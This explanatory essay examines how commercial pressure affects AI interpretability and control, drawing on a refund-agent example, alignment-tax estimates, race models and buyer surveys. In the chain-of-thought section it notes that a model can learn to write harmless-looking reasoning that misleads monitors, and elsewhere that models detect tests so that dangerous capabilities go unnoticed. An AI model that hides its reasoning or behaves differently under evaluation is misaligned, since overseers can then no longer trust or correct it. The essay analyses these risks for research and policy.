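# Designing AI systems for understandability and human control under commercial pressure

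## What are understandable and controllable AI systems, and where does commercial pressure enter?

An AI system is understandable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and why. It is controllable to the extent that people can direct, limit, correct and stop it. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can design for both properties. The work takes staff, computing power and weeks of testing, and sometimes means giving up a feature that customers would have liked. These companies also sell their models in a crowded, fast-moving market, which raises the question of whether they can afford to design this way, or might even profit from it.

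An online clothing shop might use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and with little supervision, to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a $180 coat arrived with a torn lining, the agent processes the email, looks up the order, compares the claim with the shop's refund policy, and either issues a refund or sends a refusal. The shop's manager would like to know why the agent refunded the coat but not last week's boots, and to be able to stop the agent if it starts refunding everyone. Both are difficult because of how developers make the model inside the agent.

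### How developers make a language model

That model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. No programmer writes its rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, a network of simple calculating units ("neurons") whose connections have adjustable strengths ("weights"). The network receives a stretch of text and computes a guess at the next word. Where the guess is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months.

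A pre-trained model continues text fluently but is not yet much use to a shop. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers. They then score its outputs, using human raters or automatic checks, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. Finally, they add software that connects the model to tools, in this case the shop's order database, email account and payment system.

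Engineers can print out every weight in the finished model, but they cannot tell from those billions of numbers why the coat qualified and the boots did not. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei uses a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions but do not design the exact structure that emerges.

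One obstacle to reading that structure is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Most neurons therefore take part in many unrelated concepts, and nobody will find a single neuron for torn linings. Anthropic's researchers have partly overcome this with a technique that searches for combinations of neurons corresponding to one recognisable concept. They found more than 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the researchers had found perhaps 3 per cent of the total.

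### Three kinds of understandability

People who disagree about what understandability costs often have different things in mind.

A model is interpretable by design when people can follow how it works without a separate explanation. The shop could replace the language model with a scorecard: two points if the item is less than thirty days old, one point for a photo of the damage, minus three if the customer has made more than four claims this year, and a refund at two points or above. Anyone can work out the coat's score by hand, and the score is the actual reason for the refund. But a scorecard cannot process a rambling email about a lining, so somebody has to turn the email into points first.

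A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. An analyst might delete the sentence about the lining, run the agent again and see whether the refund disappears. Anthropic's researchers have also traced the steps inside a model. When they asked one for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the internal feature for "Dallas" activate the one for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". Because any such explanation is separate from the model, it can misdescribe how the model works. Bengio and colleagues caution that techniques for explaining a model's internals need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them incorrectly.

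A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this step answered "sugar cube". A model with it wrote out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the clues and got it right. For the coat, the model might write a paragraph that the manager could read without an analyst: the order is twelve days old, the photo shows a tear and the policy covers defects, so it should pay.

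Developers adopted the chain of thought because it improved performance, and its readability was a by-product. The written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues consider automated monitors that scan this text effective at spotting flawed reasoning but also unreliable, and they note that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Researchers define monitorability as how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and internal signals together.

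### Four kinds of human control

In the most familiar form of control, the system follows instructions. The manager writes "refund defects within thirty days, nothing else", and the agent complies. Post-training produces this behaviour imperfectly, because the scores developers use in training capture only part of what they want. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards also sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data, so a rule that holds for complaints in English may not hold for those in Faroese.

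Another form of control is asking permission. The agent prepares each refund, and a clerk approves anything above $100. The clerk is the weak point because people are slow and tend to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a habit called automation bias. A clerk who has approved four hundred correct refunds will probably not look hard at the next one. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with its agents.

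The shop can also limit what the agent is able to do. It can issue a payment key that blocks any transfer above $200 and any daily total above $5,000, and it can deny the agent access to payroll. In the strict version, which engineers call sandboxing, the agent runs in a closed environment and cannot act directly on the world outside. Unlike an instruction, a limit like this works even when the agent disregards what the manager wrote. But it can also block useful actions, since an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay a refund.

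Finally, people may be able to stop and correct the system. The manager halts the agent halfway through a batch, reverses the payments that are still reversible, and rewrites the policy or asks the developer for a repaired model. Timing matters because money that has reached a fraudster's account seldom comes back. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download cannot recall a faulty version.

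An AI system can be controllable without being understandable, or understandable without being controllable. The shop can cap the spending of an agent whose reasoning nobody can read, and an agent with perfectly legible reasoning and unlimited access can still empty the account. The two do support each other, since a clerk who can see the agent's reasons can check them. The shop has a legal motive to want both. According to Franzen, Anthropic also told investors that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. If the agent promises a refund that the policy forbids, the shop may owe the money.

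### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, and the alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, popularised the term. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With "no tax", the aligned system performs just as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, aligning the system destroys all its performance.

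Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

**Capability.** Suppose an unaligned model scores Z on some task and its aligned version gets a lower score, Z′. The gap is the tax. Leike proposed converting it into money by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to reach Z. If it needs T per cent more, the tax is T per cent. For example, if the safer refund agent matches the old one only when it drafts every decision twice and the software keeps the better draft, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs the second draft for one request in ten, the tax is 10 per cent.

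Developers pay for researchers, human raters and computing during development. Leike made what he called a "pretty rough" guess that OpenAI spent 5 to 20 per cent as much on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, as it had on developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

The alignment work for GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could do the same work in three months because it could reuse data and code.

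These numbers come from one company several years ago. They illustrate what the tax consists of and are no guide to its size today.

The tax can also be negative, meaning that the safer method performs better. InstructGPT is the standard example. In OpenAI's tests, human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike pointed out that this comparison left out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may carry a tax of their own. The evaluators also preferred a model that does what they ask, and following instructions is the one form of control that is also the product, so the result does not show that developers can add permission requests, spending caps or a reliable stop button without a tax.

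### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic's finances illustrate the sums involved. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus. It went public in November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

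Rivals' release dates are the most direct source of pressure. Bengio and colleagues observe that a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor whenever it holds a model back for more testing. Anthropic's results show how quickly a change in relative quality can affect revenue. Its revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, reaching $11.5 billion according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), then grew by 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when users disliked several Claude models and Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and other rivals, though seasonal dips and customers' worries about data retention may have contributed. He called the third-quarter figure "not good growth",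 though almost any other company would be delighted with it, and safety teams have to work under such expectations.

Investors are another source of commercial pressure. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would list its shares in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) notes that Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI on revenue at the time and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A listed company publishes its results every quarter, and the effects of delaying a model show up in those results.

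It is less clear how much pressure shareholders can apply. Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a special class of shares, so outside investors cannot force faster releases by voting. But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and keep staff. The prospectus gives mixed evidence on what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear. In it, Anthropic said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. The warning and his conclusion can both be right, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from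 lawsuits, so a warning there reveals little about their priorities.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. Published totals for what the company has committed to spend on it differ because they count different things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts all commitments together at roughly $800 billion, and the $518 billion in the PYMNTS headline dates from September, before the public filing. At the third quarter's pace, $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue. The company therefore has to keep growing, and each month of extra testing delays the revenue from a new model. The need is not yet desperate, because Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand even before the share sale, by Mowshowitz's count.

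Finally, customers can leave. The clothing shop reaches its model over the internet through a standard software connection, and changing supplier may take an engineer an afternoon. Leike thought customers could switch between such products so easily that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and was less widely adopted than either, though he acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. Large buyers have even more leverage. Nolan reports that Anthropic's top five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue passes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users.

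Commercial pressure sometimes favors understandable design. Amodei argued that opacity keeps AI out of some valuable work, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. A shop that has to justify refusals to angry customers might also pay for AI whose decisions it can explain. But some harm from AI is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. For example, the victims in one case from Bengio and colleagues, fake intimate images, are not the image generator's customers, so they cannot influence the company by refusing to buy.

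Whether commerce helps or hinders is therefore a matter for evidence, and three claims are open to test:

1. The market rewards understandable and controllable systems. If so, buyers should choose them, pay more for them or stay with them longer, and not merely tell surveys that they would.
2. Such systems are less capable or less profitable. If so, a measurable tax should remain after developers have tried to reduce it, and it may differ a good deal between a readable model, a readable chain of thought and a spending cap.
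3. Standards and laws change what developers build. If so, the refund agent itself should behave differently after a rule takes effect, and not only the documents that its developer publishes about it.

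## When would a profit-seeking developer pay for safety?

A developer that cares only about profit will still pay for some safety, because accidents cost it customers. Readable reasoning, approval steps and spending caps all cost money, and they earn it back to the extent that they prevent losses the developer would otherwise bear. It invests when:

(fall in accident probability) × (its own lost business + its share of the harm to others) is greater than (cost of the safety work + profit lost to delay)

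The developer's share of the harm is whatever comes back to it through lawsuits, fines or compensation. The rest is an externality.

In a hypothetical case, a safety programme costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost the developer $2 billion in business and do $20 billion of harm to other people. If the developer bears 5 per cent of that harm, an accident costs it $3 billion in total, so the cut in risk is worth only $60 million to it and it does not invest. For the developer and everyone else together, the same cut is worth $440 million, or $340 million after paying for the programme.

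The developer decides to invest in the programme once its share of the harm passes 15 per cent, because an accident then costs it more than $5 billion. It also invests if engineers get the programme's cost below $60 million, even with no change in the law. If the programme delays a release long enough to lose another $50 million in profit, the developer's share has to pass 27.5 per cent before it invests. Anthropic took in roughly $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even a short delay could be costly, although it would postpone only the extra revenue from the new model.

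The cost of the safety work is the only one of these terms that real developers can measure directly. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous capabilities can therefore go undetected before release, and nobody knows exactly how much risk a given measure removes.

The developer's share of the harm is probably small. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leaves incentives misaligned. The survey collected opinions about who would suffer and did not measure who pays, but its results are consistent with Bengio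 and colleagues' observation that most risk management is still voluntary.

The share also shrinks as accidents grow, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer with $100 billion can cover all of a $20 billion accident but only 5 per cent of a $2 trillion one.

### When one company builds on another's model

Either the clothing shop or the developer that trained the underlying model could pay to make the shop's refund agent safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model.

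The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, decides how much more safety training to do on its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. The accidents are ordinary ones, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and only the firms pay for them. A firm's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data carry over to the firm's task, and β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulate. The provider's work helps every firm, but each firm's own data suit its task better.

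Competing firms tend to buy more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a shop's costs, so the shop sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, with three shops selling moderately similar goods (γ = 0.5, where 1 means identical), a cost saving is worth 1.67 times as much to the shop that makes it as to the industry. If β is 1, each shop has about 29 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. This is overinvestment only from the industry's point of view. Customers may want still more safety, and Tsoy's main welfare measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them.

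The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays for its safety training before it negotiates fees, and the firms can then bargain for part of the benefit. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription fee, the provider keeps half of the benefit. If ρ is also 0.5, and the firms do some safety training of their own in either case, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. Charging by the token (a small chunk of text that models process) weakens its incentive further.

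This does not necessarily make the refund agent less safe, because each shop adds to the provider's safety work until the agent meets the shop's own safety target. If the provider skimps, every shop has to repeat work the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider's spending raises the final level of safety only when it brings the agent above the shops' target.

Tsoy then works out what different policies would do:

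| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profit and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if firms already exceed it; otherwise firms rise to the minimum and the provider invests at least as much as before | Firms pay more, and may drop the model if the rule is very strict |
| Minimum safety investment for the provider, with audits | The provider does more and firms may do less, but the total never falls | A moderate rule can raise industry profit; a very strict one can drive the provider out |
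| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Falls |
| Subsidies for safety work | Rises if the money goes to firms that are topping up, or to the provider where firms add nothing | Rises, at public expense |
| Moving existing liability from firms to the provider | No change | No change, because the provider raises its fees to match |
| Adding new liability for the provider | Rises if safety work can prevent most of the cost; otherwise it can fall | Falls |

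The finding about moving liability depends on the two sides being able to renegotiate. That applies much more to Anthropic's largest customers, who have real bargaining power, than to a clothing shop that pays the listed price.

Tsoy also argues that adding providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as switching between them is difficult. If switching were free, providers would undercut one another until none made a profit. The single-provider result therefore fits a bank that has spent a year building its systems around one model better than it fits a simple refund agent, which is easy to move to another provider. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes, for which firms' ordinary accident costs are a poor guide.

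### When developers race

The profit a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do. The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each lab has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each lab chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster. The lab whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. If a disaster happens, every lab gets nothing.

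Suppose that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a lab gains nothing when a rival wins. If no lab knows its own capability or its rivals', each of n labs chooses a safety level of 1/n. At that level, a small cut in safety would raise a lab's chance of winning by the same proportion as it lowers the chance of avoiding disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 50 per cent with two labs and 80 per cent with five.

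If every lab knows every other lab's capability, the leader's level of safety can't exceed its lead, or the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning its own precautions. The average gap between the top two labs is 1/(n + 1) with n labs, so the risk is 67 per cent with two labs and 83 per cent with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach the same general conclusions, that extra teams and extra information about capabilities both add danger.

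Labs take fewer risks when skill matters more than cutting corners, or when they have a stake in one another's success. If each lab values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, two labs that know nothing about capabilities choose full safety. A windfall clause, under which developers promise to share extraordinary profits, would work roughly this way.

Letting labs observe one another can still make a race safer. The model above leaves this out because each lab moves only once and cannot respond to another's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier creates the danger, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the latest when another step would raise profits at a slower rate than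 the rate at which it risks disaster. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it and stop too.

If the news travels slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When trust is so low that each firm thinks the other is likely a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because it encourages each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

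A developer therefore has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh quote Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The situation they describe is close to the one in the model, except that a real developer can quietly restart a training run, so rivals would have to keep watching after it stopped.

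*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a bleaker prediction: in its model, players deploy early when being first brings a large advantage, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of these forces. In the model, three labs compete through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A rule that sets the same pace for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the probability to 4.1 per cent.

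In this model, the labs race because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the prize contest alone closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk. Gan's figures also imply that keeping the contest but making each lab bear all the danger it creates would close roughly 60 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each motive amplifies the other, so weakening either one closes much of the gap. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, since its rivals slow only part of the way.

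I would not rely on the exact numbers. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the rivalry so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The calibration therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. The labs' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers during the race.

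### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to race for small sums of money. They asked each player to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

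Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner then risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Among the 338 players in the main analysis, 64 per cent of choices were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent were unsafe when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later. Before collecting data, they had predicted that players would choose more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' appetite for gambling would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

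The payoffs make this less surprising. In a nine-round game at the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe split the prize and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins outright. Even with a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, that player can expect about 99 points, which limits the effect of a harsher penalty.

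When they explored the data afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players tended to copy each other. In one of their regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who trailed was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only barely (p = 0.048). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

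Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment does not measure how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. As in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model by Han and colleagues, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, which leaves out the externality. Participants also played for only a couple of pounds and had no board, safety team or lawyers. The copying is still worth taking seriously because it appeared without the investor pressure that a real developer faces.

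### Which kind of safety is worth buying?

A developer with a safety budget can spend it on making a system behave better on average or on making its behavior easier to predict. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) compares the two in a simple setting. An AI agent sees the right action, a number between 0 and 1, and overshoots it by some bias, much as a refund agent might pay out too much. The human does not know the bias but holds a belief about it with a mean and a spread. A system counts as better aligned when the mean is lower and as more interpretable when the spread is smaller. The human's loss is the square of the error.

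Suppose system A always overshoots by 0.30, and everyone knows it. System B overshoots by either 0 or 0.44, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which. B is better aligned on average, with a mean overshoot of 0.22, but less interpretable. With no limits on what the agent may do, the expected loss is the square of the mean overshoot plus the variance, which is 0.090 for A and 0.097 for B, so the human should choose A.

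If the human can also forbid any action above a cap, the best cap is 1 minus the square root of that same sum, or about 0.7 for both systems. The expected loss falls to 0.054 for A and 0.048 for B, so B becomes the better choice. The cap restrains B if it turns out to be badly biased, and adds little loss if it doesn't.

A customer who can cap an agent's actions therefore has less reason to pay for understanding it. For some systems with a large average bias, Bergemann and colleagues find that more interpretability makes the outcome slightly worse, because the cap already limits the harm in bad cases and less uncertainty also means fewer good cases. But as a system becomes better aligned, each improvement in interpretability is worth more, because the human gives the system more freedom and errors in judging it matter more.

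This fits a refund agent reasonably well, since refunds are in dollars and the shop can cap them, but it fits a programming agent badly because no single number separates harmless code from dangerous code. The definition of interpretability is also narrow, because it covers only how sure people are about a system's bias and leaves out other uses of understanding, such as explaining to a customer why the boots did not qualify.

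### Where the models and the companies differ

In the AI market of 2026, a developer can fall behind and survive, as OpenAI has after losing ground to Anthropic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman instead assume that the winner takes everything. A developer that ships a month late loses some customers but can win them back with its next model, so for ordinary releases the race models probably overstate how much a developer loses by being cautious. The models become more plausible if AI takes over most AI research and a small lead starts to compound, which is the period Gan describes.

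Not all developers simply maximise profit. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to fund safety work that fails the investment condition. But founder control can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger is greatest when each lab sees no value in a rival's victory, and a founder who considers competitors reckless may take that view.

The assumption that safety requires a sacrifice most needs checking. The race models assume that safety work slows a developer down. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training costs money but never makes a model less useful. Neither assumption can hold for every safety measure. An approval step makes a refund agent slower, while training InstructGPT to follow instructions made it a better product. A developer will adopt a safety measure that brings in more revenue than it costs, even if the developer doesn't have to pay for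 any harm to others.

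## Do customers reward AI that they can understand and control?

Customers pay for control over AI when it saves them work or protects their own money. The evidence that they pay for AI they can understand is much weaker. Many say they want it, but few appear to choose a supplier or accept a higher price because of it.

### The case that control sells

Suppose a clerk at the clothing shop needs four minutes to decide a refund alone, and three minutes to check one that the AI agent has prepared. The agent saves only a quarter of the clerk's time if the clerk has to check every refund, but more than nine-tenths if it is predictable enough that the clerk can check just one in ten. The shop should pay far more for the predictable agent than for one that needs every refund checked, even if both write equally good emails.

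Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, makes this argument about business software in general. Companies can tolerate unpredictable AI where mistakes matter little, but in critical work they still need a person to oversee it, and they spend heavily on guardrails. Albergotti regards this as a business problem that has already slowed adoption. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the Microsoft team in the title, had said the team would give up some capability to keep people in control. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, and Albergotti thinks they would be happy with AI that has average intelligence and "superhuman reliability".

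Reliability is different from understandability, though, because a shop will stop checking an agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 whether or not anyone can explain how it works. Albergotti also doubts that developers can easily make agents that reliable, because he thinks unpredictability is part of what makes the models powerful.

Amodei argues that understanding how AI works has commercial value. He gives the examples of lenders, who must explain their decisions, and scientists. AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often cannot understand the patterns it finds, so the predictions bring little biological insight. For a drug company, the explanation may be worth more than the prediction. Amodei also argues that interpretability would help developers set bounds on a model's possible errors, which could allow AI to be used where a few mistakes do great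 harm. He set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. These are a chief executive's forecasts about his own product, and he offered no sales figures to support them.

Some AI safety researchers use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects to make AI safer and also to raise its profits within about three to twelve months. One example is training on human ratings, as with InstructGPT. Another is Elicit, an AI research assistant that splits a literature review into steps. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so being able to check the process is much of what they pay for.

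Developers can pursue only the windfalls they know about, and companies that find one have a reason to keep it secret. The short horizon also excludes safety work whose benefits take years to appear.

### What buyers say and what they do

Businesses worry about relying on AI. When YouGov asked UK businesses what held them back from embracing it fully, 39 per cent cited accuracy or reliability. In 2024, British financial firms told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, that they rated the safety, security and robustness of models as their biggest constraint apart from regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

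Many UK financial firms have adopted AI without fully understanding it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of firms were already using AI. Nearly half of those users had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

The same gap appears with agents. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90 per cent said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66 per cent said they trusted such agents. More than a fifth must therefore work in organisations that use agents they do not trust.

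For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Of those using or considering AI, 65 per cent gave efficiency or productivity as a reason, and 5 per cent gave quality or accuracy. Most of the businesses interviewed at greater length said that their doubts about trust had neither prevented nor delayed adoption. However, the survey's list of possible obstacles did not include accuracy or explainability, so the results do not show how many firms were put off by these concerns.

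The evidence is better that checking AI output takes a lot of work. In DSIT's survey, 67 per cent of AI users applied significant human input or checking to the output, and only 2 per cent applied none. Few of the businesses interviewed at length had a set procedure for checking. Usually the person who had asked for the text read it over, which works for a blog post but would be harder for an agent handling thousands of refunds.

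Adoption has grown quickly even though the leading models remain opaque. Britain's statistics agency, the ONS, found that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in late 2023. About 41 per cent reported no barriers to adoption, and those that reported barriers mostly named expertise and cost. But only 10 per cent of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively. This fits fairly well with Albergotti's account that firms adopt opaque AI where mistakes do little harm and hesitate to go further.

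Few financial firms cite explainability as a benefit of AI, even though explanations should sell best in finance, where lenders have to justify their decisions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Of the 241 financial firms asked what value AI brought them, 53 per cent named speed and scalability, and only 10 per cent chose the category that combined explainability, transparency, trust, ethics and auditability. Vendors seem to have noticed that few firms choose this category, since only 12 per cent of them promoted it.

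This does not prove that the firms are indifferent. In workshops that the Bank for International Settlements held with banks and supervisors, participants described little appetite for using generative AI or agents in high-stakes work. They attributed this caution to missing guidance from supervisors as well as to opacity. A vendor may therefore lose a sale because its system lacks explanations, even if good explanations would not let it charge more.

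There is even less evidence on prices. Developers sell administrator controls, spending limits and activity logs in their business plans, which usually cost more than consumer plans. Some companies value these features, but the same plans also include higher usage limits and promises about privacy, so it is impossible to tell from the price how much customers pay for control alone.

Models with downloadable weights give a buyer another kind of control, because the buyer can run them on its own computers and keep using a version it likes. In the Cambridge survey, 15 per cent of financial firms used one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Use was higher in emerging and developing economies (18 per cent) than in advanced ones (11 per cent), and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that such models help institutions with fewer resources by lowering costs. Lower costs may therefore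 explain their use better than control does.

In a survey commissioned by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, 52 per cent of consumers said they would pay more for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. Bernama's *Usercentrics* gives the average premium as 7 per cent. Respondents did not have to pay the premium, and the question was about the use of personal data, not how a model reaches its answers.

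### Can buyers recognise a better system?

Buyers who want a safer AI system can choose one only if they can tell which systems are safer. Economists call a market where buyers cannot judge quality a "market for lemons", after the slang for bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small version of this market. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". One group got no information about the systems' quality, and another saw each system's accuracy score. A third group, in a market with many lemons, saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of each system's data.

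Without information about the systems, people used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Seeing the accuracy scores improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of low-quality systems. But participants who saw all the information still delegated only about 58 per cent of their predictions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, which left them around 20 per cent worse off than if they had delegated everything.

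A simple, credible score can therefore help a better product win customers. The scores in the experiment were always true, but real vendors choose which test results to publish. Accuracy is also much easier to score than the reliability of a stop button or the honesty of a chain of thought.

People may undervalue explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to predict whether borrowers would repay real loans and measured how much they would pay for an explanation of an AI's forecast. In the standard method Chan used, each person names the most they would pay and buys only if a randomly drawn price is no higher. Misstating that amount can only hurt them, so they have a reason to be truthful.

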